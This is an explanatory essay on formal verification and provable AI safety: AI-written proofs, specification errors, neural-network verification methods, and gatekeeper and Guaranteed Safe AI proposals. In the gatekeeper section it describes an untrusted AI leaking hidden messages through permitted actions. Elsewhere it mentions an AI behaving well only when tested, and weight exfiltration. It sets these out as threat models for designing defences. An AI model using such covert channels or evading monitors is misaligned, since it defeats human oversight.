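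In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers it hard to deny that Kleppmann's forecast has come true, citing the number of new verification companies and the interest from developers of leading coding tools. (He credits Claude with a billion lines of Rocq for the open-source libraries, far above OpenNET's figure.) The new companies and developer interest are good evidence of enthusiasm and investment, but weaker evidence that ordinary programmers now prove their code. Specialists led all the large projects of 2026.

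### The specification bottleneck

Kleppmann expected that once machines wrote the proofs, the hard part would be specifying what to prove. By late 2026 this had become the standard objection to AI-written proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the company Runtime Verification, explain this objection in detail in *The proof is in the spec*. If a language model writes the formal model of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, either can be wrong without the proof checker or any person catching the error.

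To verify a queue shared by several threads, someone must first decide which property to prove. The queue might have to return items in the order they arrived, keep working when one thread stalls, or only avoid corrupting memory. Someone must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another thread can interrupt. A prover can start only after these choices are made, and if they are wrong, even a valid proof won't show that the queue works as intended.

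Tolmach and Klaus cite several studies in which models wrote poor specifications. In one, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a widely used distributed database, in the specification language TLA+. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, the protocol that etcd follows. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another, a model of a similar system kept every vote that a server had received, although the real program replaces old votes with new ones. Specifications from leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

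Models can also make a false statement provable. One study gave them a deliberately wrong piece of algebra, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into Lean wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here x must be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the condition can never hold, any conclusion follows from it, including the false one, as with r < r. The researchers saw this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested. In another study, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Runtime Verification sells expert help with such problems and has an interest in stressing them, but these results come from other groups.

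Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that the stakes are rising because people understand less of a program when AI agents write it. Verification is one way to make up for this. If people read neither the code nor the proof, the specification may be the only part that anyone understands.

Kleppmann argued that specifications are much easier to write than proofs, though they still need expertise and careful thought. The 2026 projects mostly support his view. The trusted part of the Signal work makes up about 0.4% of its length and includes the processor model, which other projects could reuse.

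A second reply is to take specifications from something people already rely on, as CompCert's developers did with the C standard. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for the company's cryptographic library, where published standards define the right answer but the optimised code looks very different from them. Theorem's *lf-lean* generates specifications automatically. Its tool reads a program in Rocq and produces the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy, so people need to review one generator instead of a separate specification for each program. Theorem argues that much new code in large projects likewise rearranges old code and could inherit its specification.

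This works as long as the old program or standard is right. A fuzz test yields only the property its author thought to test, and a program that does something new has no earlier version to match.

The objection that a model may not match the code has a stronger answer for xv6 and Signal, because the proofs are about the binaries themselves and not an AI-written description of them. The proofs still depend on a model of the processor and its surroundings. Many projects can share and test a processor model, so an error in it is more likely to be found, as happened with RISC-V. The surroundings vary more from program to program, so *Pre-QED*, a November 2026 paper on how to specify a program's environment for AI provers, offers its test set-ups to other researchers as open challenges.

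People can also test a specification. They can put old bugs back, as DeepMind did, or have agents search for contradictions, as in the *Vero* test. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Each method catches some mistakes with little effort, but needs something to compare with, whether a known bug, a working program or a second statement of the same requirement. None can reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

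## Verifying neural networks directly

The proofs that AI agents wrote for Signal and xv6 are about code that people designed. Proving anything about the trained neural networks that the agents run on is much harder.

A network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The program that carries them out is short, and engineers could verify it like any other, but this would prove only that it does the arithmetic correctly. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. seL4's developers could state more than 150 invariants because they knew why they had built each part of the kernel as they did. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a particular weight. There is usually no specification either, because people tend to train a network when they can't write down what they want, such as a formula for which pictures show a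 cat.

Researchers in neural-network verification therefore mostly prove narrower properties, for every input in a stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the most common one, local robustness. If c is the correct class for an input x, a network is robust at x when:

```
for every x′ within distance ε of x,
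the network puts x′ in class c
```

The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the input. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, with ε set to one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the property covers about 10^1,465 pictures.

A proof of robustness does not show that a network can distinguish one kind of image from another, since a network that labelled every image a cat would be perfectly robust on every picture of a cat. The proof also covers only inputs close to the ones someone chose to check.

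### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the smallest and largest value that each unit can take, one layer at a time. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
s  = h1 − h2 + 0.5
```

The network outputs "class A" if s is positive and "class B" otherwise. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and s is 2.5, so the output is A. Suppose A is correct. With ε = 1, each input can take any value from 0 to 2.

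1. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 4, and so does h1.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h2 lies between 0 and 2.
3. s is therefore at least 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and at most 4 − 0 + 0.5 = 4.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this is not a proof. But s can never be −1.5, because that would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 2 at once, and h1 is 0 only if both inputs are 0, while h2 is 2 only if x1 is 2. The bound is too low because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same inputs.

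The error grows with depth. In an example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, each layer turns a pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), so two layers turn it into (2a, 2b). If a and b start between −1 and 1, the true range after two layers is −2 to 2, but the intervals give −4 to 4. Every two layers double the true range and quadruple the computed range, so after 20 layers the interval is about 1,000 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect when they used intervals in parts of networks that read handwritten digits. The final bounds differed from those of a tighter method by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to about 800 in a six-layer one.

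The tighter method, CROWN, bounds each unit with a linear formula in the original inputs. In the small network, h1 is exactly x1 + x2, which is never negative. For h2, a straight line drawn above the ReLU's graph gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Substituting both into the formula for s gives:

```
s ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 + 0.5
  = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 0.5
  ≥ −0.5
```

This is closer to the truth but still negative.

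### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from h2, which is sometimes zero and sometimes not. A verifier can treat the two cases separately:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and s = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and s = 2·x2 + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

The cases cover every input, so the network is robust at (1, 1). In general, a branch-and-bound verifier computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose, splits the problem on one ReLU or halves an input's range. It repeats this on each part until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time. Given unlimited time, it always reaches an answer for a ReLU network.

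Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. Good bounds usually settle most of these combinations in large groups, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-complete.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

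Katz and colleagues published that result along with a verifier called Reluplex, which they tried on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The 45 networks each have 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the encounter, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write real specifications. For example, the network must not indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

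Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition, which began in 2020, now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, 13 tools tried to answer 3,373 questions by either proving a property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). It answered 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without branching produced only 544 proofs, though it had results for fewer benchmarks.

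The networks in the competition vary widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is suitable for the encounter |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of one brightness step don't alter the class |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The obstacle appears at about the requested distance |
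| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | Small changes don't alter the class |

α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, with at most 100 for each benchmark, so it must have answered some questions in every one, including VGG16 and the vision transformers. The total does not reveal how many of those answers were proofs. For the vision transformers most probably were, since α,β-CROWN's own developers, who proposed that benchmark, had removed nearly all the questions with easily found counterexamples.

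The 94% would probably be lower for networks that nobody had prepared for verification. Some developers train networks specifically to make them easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. One such network classified 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network classified 66% of the images correctly and would still do so after changes of two brightness steps. A network trained to withstand eight steps classified 57% correctly, and 35% could be proven robust to changes of that size. Even on networks trained this way, 5% of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

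These results also have a larger trusted base than a proof in Isabelle or Lean. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most users have to trust the verifier when it reports that a property holds. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers include some networks with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Researchers are working on verifiers that produce checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require them.

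### Why parameter counts misstate the gap

The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. The first ratio understates the gap, because VGG16 is a simpler kind of network and the verification questions about it are narrow.

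The difficulty of verifying a network depends heavily on how many of its inputs can vary. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs change, each within a small range. A language model has to handle any text, and even short prompts are far too numerous to try one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if a verifier can only query the model, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with prompt length. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid trying every prompt, but it still needs a compact description of the set of prompts it covers.

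The type of calculation also affects how hard a network is to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which linear formulas fit well. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, and the products are harder to bound. The competition's vision transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly, because their designers kept them manageable by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component with a simpler one. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that works towards bounds for large GPT models.

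The biggest difference is in the properties being verified. One benchmark allows the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Even a proof that a huge language model is locally robust would be little evidence that it is safe, because changing one word of a prompt, such as "not", should often change the answer.

The sentence filter shows how hard it is to specify anything about language. Its two small networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated reworded versions, used a language model to turn each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier then tries to prove that a network puts every point in the box in the same class. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

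### Compact proofs from interpretability

A different approach is to find out how a particular network works and use that knowledge in the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Because the task has an exact specification, they could prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy across all 16.8 million possible sequences.

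The transformers had learned to give larger numbers more attention and to copy what they attended to. A transformer's attention determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output, and here each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplied its attention by about 3.4. For the sequence 3, 10, 7, 9, the 10 gets about 76% of the attention and the 9 about 22%, so 10 gets the highest score.

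The most direct proof runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the largest number is 10 and the last is 9, the worst case is when the other numbers are all the same, so the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

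| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also simplify parts of the network | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less work than the second but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points, although the networks are just as accurate. Without a more careful way of adding up error terms, the third proof's guarantee falls to 35%. Gross and colleagues also found that guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

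The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify resembles the problem with intervals. When they simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, each simplification caused a small error. These errors hardly build up in the real network, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which may be useful but would not be proofs.

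Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models with sequences of various lengths, but all the models had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. They left larger models and more complex tasks to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025 and treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Judging explanations this way could be valuable for interpretability even if nobody ever uses compact proofs to prove a large model safe.

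### The argument from intractable weights

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and says he likes formal verification, considers model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools to handle usefully. VGG16 is only about 20 times smaller than such a model, so size alone doesn't establish his point. The properties that people want to prove about language models, and the range of text these models must handle, make his argument much stronger.

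He also objects that many proofs treat the numbers in a computer as real numbers, which makes their conclusions "completely irrelevant". Computers round their results, so in the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, so one network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

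*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers responded in 2026 by running every counterexample with the same software version and accepting output errors of up to 0.0001 without a penalty. They concede that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

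A proof about a small network can hold despite rounding, so "completely irrelevant" is too strong there. If the proof shows that s is at least 0.5, rounding errors of a millionth can't change the answer. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. In a large model, however, someone would have to bound the rounding errors through every layer, and those bounds would loosen with depth too. Large models also often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors much larger.

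Steve Omohundro disagrees with Hatfield-Dodds about most of provable safety but largely accepts this part of his case. He points to successful work on simpler networks and recommends *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook that explains interval bounds and more precise alternatives. According to the book, the methods can overestimate severely but work well in practice. Omohundro agrees, though, that they are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He and Tegmark therefore propose gatekeepers, which check an AI system's outputs rather than its weights. Because a leading critic and a leading advocate agree on this, it is reasonable to think that, at least with current methods, provable safety for advanced AI will have to come from something other than bounds on the weights.

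### Whether AI-written proofs change this

With AI, verifiers already take much less work to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It answered 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research at several universities.

But loose bounds, computing time and memory limit proofs of a network's robustness more than human labour ever did. Once someone has set up α,β-CROWN, it produces each proof without human guidance, whereas people had to guide every line of the original seL4 proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units takes up about 4 gigabytes before verification starts. They cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% for some networks by dividing the weights between two GPUs. During branch and bound, however,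 most of the memory went to values that the verifier adjusts for each unit, which dividing the weights did not reduce. AI models may well discover tighter bounds and better ways to split problems, but just writing more proofs won't tighten a loose bound.

Cheap AI labour could help more with compact proofs. People had to work out how the small transformers found the largest number before they could shorten the proof, and AI agents could do the same kind of work on much larger networks. This would work only where there is structure to find. If Gross and colleagues are right that some of a network's behaviour has no short explanation, an agent could produce only a proof that is extremely long or too weak to be useful. The agent would also need a specification to prove, and none exists yet for most of what people want from a language model.

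In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying the network. If someone invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, he says, we would ask them to write it as code and then verify the code, and we could treat a powerful AI system the same way. The AI-written software proofs of 2026 make this more realistic for tasks that ordinary code can do well. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. He expects people to keep running networks for those tasks and to need some other way to manage the risk.

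## Proposals to surround an AI system with proofs

Because nobody can prove much about the weights of a large network, advocates of provable AI safety want to put proofs around the network instead. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that powerful machines should run a program or carry out an action only if it comes with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues followed in 2024 with Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for bounding the probability that an AI system does harm. Both papers build on the methods behind seL4 and CompCert, but parts of both would require kinds of proof that neither team attempted.

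### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

The 2023 proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the user's machine checks the proof before running the program. Necula's rules were modest, such as a ban on treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want much stronger rules, because AI may be able to find proofs too complex for people to discover.

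"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" also proposes extending proofs to physical devices. In a "provable contract", secure hardware controls a device and checks each action against a formal specification before allowing it. Examples include a plane that will not fly into buildings and a GPU that will not run code without a proof. A "meta-contract" would govern how people may change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

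"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" describes how requiring proofs of safety could stop a terrorist group from using AI to create and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a dangerous virus, the data centre would not run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. The paper proposes protecting nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

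As in Tegmark's rocket example, the deployed programs would mostly be ordinary code. AI would write the code and prove that it meets a specification, which people would control. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought that writing the code and proving it were the two really hard steps. AI agents have since become good at both, so more of the difficulty now lies in the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro mainly argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. That is true, but a proof only shows that something is impossible in a model, and a clever attacker will look for places where the real machine differs from the model. They also call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. The replay attack on the HACMS quadcopter is a reason to doubt this, because the attacker's message carried valid credentials.

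### A bound on the probability of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a simple form, the guarantee is:

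```
for every world model M in a stated set,
the probability of harm according to M is at most ε
```

The guarantee covers a set of models because designers have no good basis for giving some events a probability. They can estimate how likely a part is to fail if they have tested it thousands of times, but not what a rival company will do next year. Designers can handle this second kind of uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty, by including a model for each possibility without deciding how likely each one is.

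Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees when a proof is not feasible, including an estimate of the bound that becomes more accurate with more computing time. They think society should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable through collective deliberation.

Proponents compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone is reliable only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But if other drivers learn that such cars always give way and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate no longer holds. An AI system that could recognise a test might also behave well only while people were testing it.

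A bound relative to a model has its own weak point. Suppose that designers prove a bound of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that none of their models is right. Then:

```
P(harm) ≤ ε + P(every model in the set is wrong)
        ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01
```

The total is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the models are wrong, so a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. Most of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI is over whether anyone can build such a model.

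### One action through a gatekeeper

Omohundro proposes placing a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The AI may choose its actions by any method, but it must submit a proof with each one. CompCert's developers handled register allocation in a similar way, using unverified code to propose an answer and a verified checker to accept or reject it.

Suppose that once a minute, an AI system sets the heater on an industrial tank to a level from 0 to 10. The liquid is at 40 degrees and must never go above 50. According to the world model, each level adds between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees over the next minute, and the surroundings add or remove up to 1 degree.

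1. The AI proposes setting 7, with a proof that the liquid will stay within the limit for the next minute. In the worst case the temperature reaches 40 + 7 × 1.2 + 1 = 49.4 degrees.
2. The gatekeeper checks every step of the proof and confirms that its conclusion is the required one. It then passes the setting to the heater.
3. If the AI had proposed setting 8, the worst case would have been 50.6 degrees. No valid proof exists, so the gatekeeper would have refused, even though the liquid would probably have reached only about 48.

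The gatekeeper's check doesn't depend on why the AI chose 7 or whether its intentions were good. But if a technician has installed a stronger heater that adds 1.5 degrees per unit, the liquid could reach 51.5 degrees even though the proof is valid.

An action that is proved safe for the next minute may also make a later failure unavoidable. Suppose the tank can be cooled only by opening a cold-water valve, and the liquid can warm by another 5 degrees before the water takes effect. After a minute at setting 7, the tank might be at 49.4 degrees with no way to keep it below 50. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, recommends the black-box simplex architecture to deal with this problem. The gatekeeper allows an action only if a simple backup controller could still recover afterwards. Here the highest setting it could allow is 3, which gives a worst case of 40 + 3.6 + 1 + 5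 = 49.6 degrees.

An untrusted AI might also use permitted actions to send hidden messages. The gatekeeper would accept any setting from 0 to 3, so each choice can carry two bits of information. If the AI chose a setting every minute, it could send 360 bytes a day to anyone who could see the dial. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where several answers are acceptable, designers could limit how many the AI may choose from.

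### Three aims that need different proofs

People use "provably safe AI" for at least three aims, and the record of verified software supports them to very different degrees:

| Aim | Example of what someone must prove | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the computers around an AI system | No program can read another's memory without permission | seL4 and the HACMS aircraft |
| Check each output against a narrow specification | This new compiler pass preserves what programs do | CompCert |
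| Prevent harm in the world | No action by the AI system injures anyone | The HACMS ground robot, for one kind of collision |

Proposals to secure the computers that run AI systems have the best precedents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI agent can upload. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief would need 100 days to copy the weights if the network let out only 10 gigabytes a day. The limit would not stop a short, harmful message. The agenda also proposes verified boundaries between AI agents that share a machine, and activity logs guaranteed to be complete and unaltered.

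RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre for running AI models. It would have strictly separate sections, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols for communication between sections. RAND considers the design feasible with existing technology, but its fixed software and limited connections make it better suited to national security and emergency services than to general use.

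Another project, Keystone, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software saves time by handling requests together and reusing earlier calculations, and a mistake could expose one customer's queries to another customer. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the plan to prove that the fast software refines a mathematical function defining the right result. seL4 is a good precedent for such a proof. But the proof would only show that the software had run the model correctly, and a correctly run model can still give dangerous advice.

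Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Others reply that a careful developer's plans could fail if someone stole its model, and that anyone who confines an untrusted AI needs a secure place to confine it. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes an AI control researcher who said "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", referring to the standard program for logging in to remote computers. The reply is convincing that several approaches to AI safety need secure computers, but secure computers don't determine what an AI system should be allowed to do through its permitted channels.

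Checking each output works when people can write down what a good output is, which is often possible for code and sometimes for engineering plans. Ammann thinks Guaranteed Safe AI suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. One critic asked her what fraction of economically valuable work that leaves. If the fraction is small, companies will have a strong incentive to run AI systems without a gatekeeper.

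There is hardly any precedent for proving that a system prevents harm in general. The HACMS robot proof covered only collisions, and it relied on a model of motion like the one that failed in another of the program's vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical definitions of harm and causation, but concede that neither concept is easy to formalise in general.

### The DNA synthesis machine

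People can easily confuse these aims, as the argument over DNA synthesis shows. Laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make parts of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is harmless to people, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would have to extend down to quantum chemistry. Andrew Dickson similarly objected that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule.

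Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would only have to enforce it:

```
for every sequence s,
if the machine makes s, then s is on the approved list
```

Engineers could prove this about a machine's software with existing methods. They would still have to stop people from tampering with the hardware, and Omohundro has proposed designs for that. But his reply is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which also said that AI design software would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson had good reason to read it as they did.

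The approved list is a much better proposal. It replaces the question of whether an output is harmful with the question of whether it meets a narrow specification, but the board still has to judge harm without a proof. Researchers often order DNA that nobody has made before, so the board would have to constantly approve new sequences or delay their work. It would also have to consider whether someone could join several harmless fragments into a harmful sequence.

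Ammann thinks that people could eventually prove facts about the biology itself, such as that a virus can't infect humans. She argues that it would be enough to pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 relevant ones, that would mean 50,000 calculations, each about a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres.

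This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which are meant to enter cells. Ammann accepts this, and also says the plan is too hard for current science. But proving that DNA cannot cause an infection would not prove that it is safe, because DNA that codes for a toxin could be dangerous even if no virus ever entered a cell.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the methods structural engineers use to calculate the forces on a bridge. Both rely on models of the physical world. But Dickson notes that supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI go far beyond ordinary engineering in hoping to get strong proofs and formal guarantees from such models. He doubts that the models can provide them, because there is nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology.

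Omohundro disagrees about physics, arguing that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules built on them. A commenter under Dickson's essay answered that engineers seldom derive their models from those laws. They measure how materials behave, choose approximations that suit the job, and add safety margins for effects they can't model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not, in practice, predict how it freezes under pressure. Both may be right, since the laws can be complete and still be of little use to a verifier if nobody can do the calculations.

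Ammann's defence is that a world model can do without complete laws or exact predictions as long as it is sound, which means that it allows for everything that could really happen. She calls a vague but sound model a conservative over-approximation. The model of the tank is one, because it gives ranges for the effects of the heater and the surroundings. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be.

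Ammann also argues that a model can leave out most of the detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented this contact with three extra springs, and the robot learned to play well enough to beat some human opponents. She concedes that the approximation came with no proven limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that anyone can prove them sound.

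An overly cautious model can also make a guarantee useless. In the model of the tank, the surroundings may add 1 degree every minute. If the tank starts at 40 degrees and the heater stays off, the model allows it to reach 51 degrees after 11 minutes. Nobody could therefore use the model to prove that leaving the heater off for that long is safe, although a hot tank would normally cool. Interval bounds on deep neural networks become too loose in much the same way.

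Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing safety only for a limited period, and then shutting the system down or switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A better argument can sometimes cover any length of time. Suppose that a controller halves the gap between the tank's temperature and 40 degrees every minute, after which the surroundings add or remove up to 1 degree. If the gap is at most 2 degrees now, then a minute later it is at most:

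```
2/2 + 1 = 2
```

The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the tank stays between 38 and 42 degrees indefinitely. This is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division proof. Control engineers use barrier functions to mark out regions that a system can't leave. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann hopes that AI systems will find such functions for much more complicated machines. As with other proofs, a small trusted checker could confirm the result.

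Hatfield-Dodds remains unconvinced. He called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative, or that people could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on current and near-future AI to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that different people often make these two arguments, but still found the mismatch frustrating. He called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration, even if it meant losing a bet he had made.

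His claim about over-approximation is too sweeping. The tank is a trivial case, but engineers do bound the behaviour of physical systems, and the neural network verification competition includes informative bounds on small controllers. His complaint about domains is harder to answer. Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to manipulate people who talk to them, and another critic asked her how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Her general answer is to contain such a system and let out only results that a verifier can check. This avoids having to model psychology but rules out much of what people use AI for.

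Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both favour monitoring AI systems while they run. In Ammann's version, a monitor compares the world with the model and switches to a more cautious controller if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee depends on the model being right, which is what the monitor checks. In the tank example, the monitor could detect the stronger heater after a minute at a low setting. If a harm happens all at once, the monitor might detect the error only afterwards.

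Ammann limits her claims for the method to AI systems that could greatly help someone cause a catastrophe but could not discover new physical principles just by calculating. A system that could discover such principles might find effects missing from every model in the set.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple founded the programme, which has been running since mid-2024. Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models and proofs, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that a proof of concept would "materially change how we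 think about AI safety" (ARIA, 2024).

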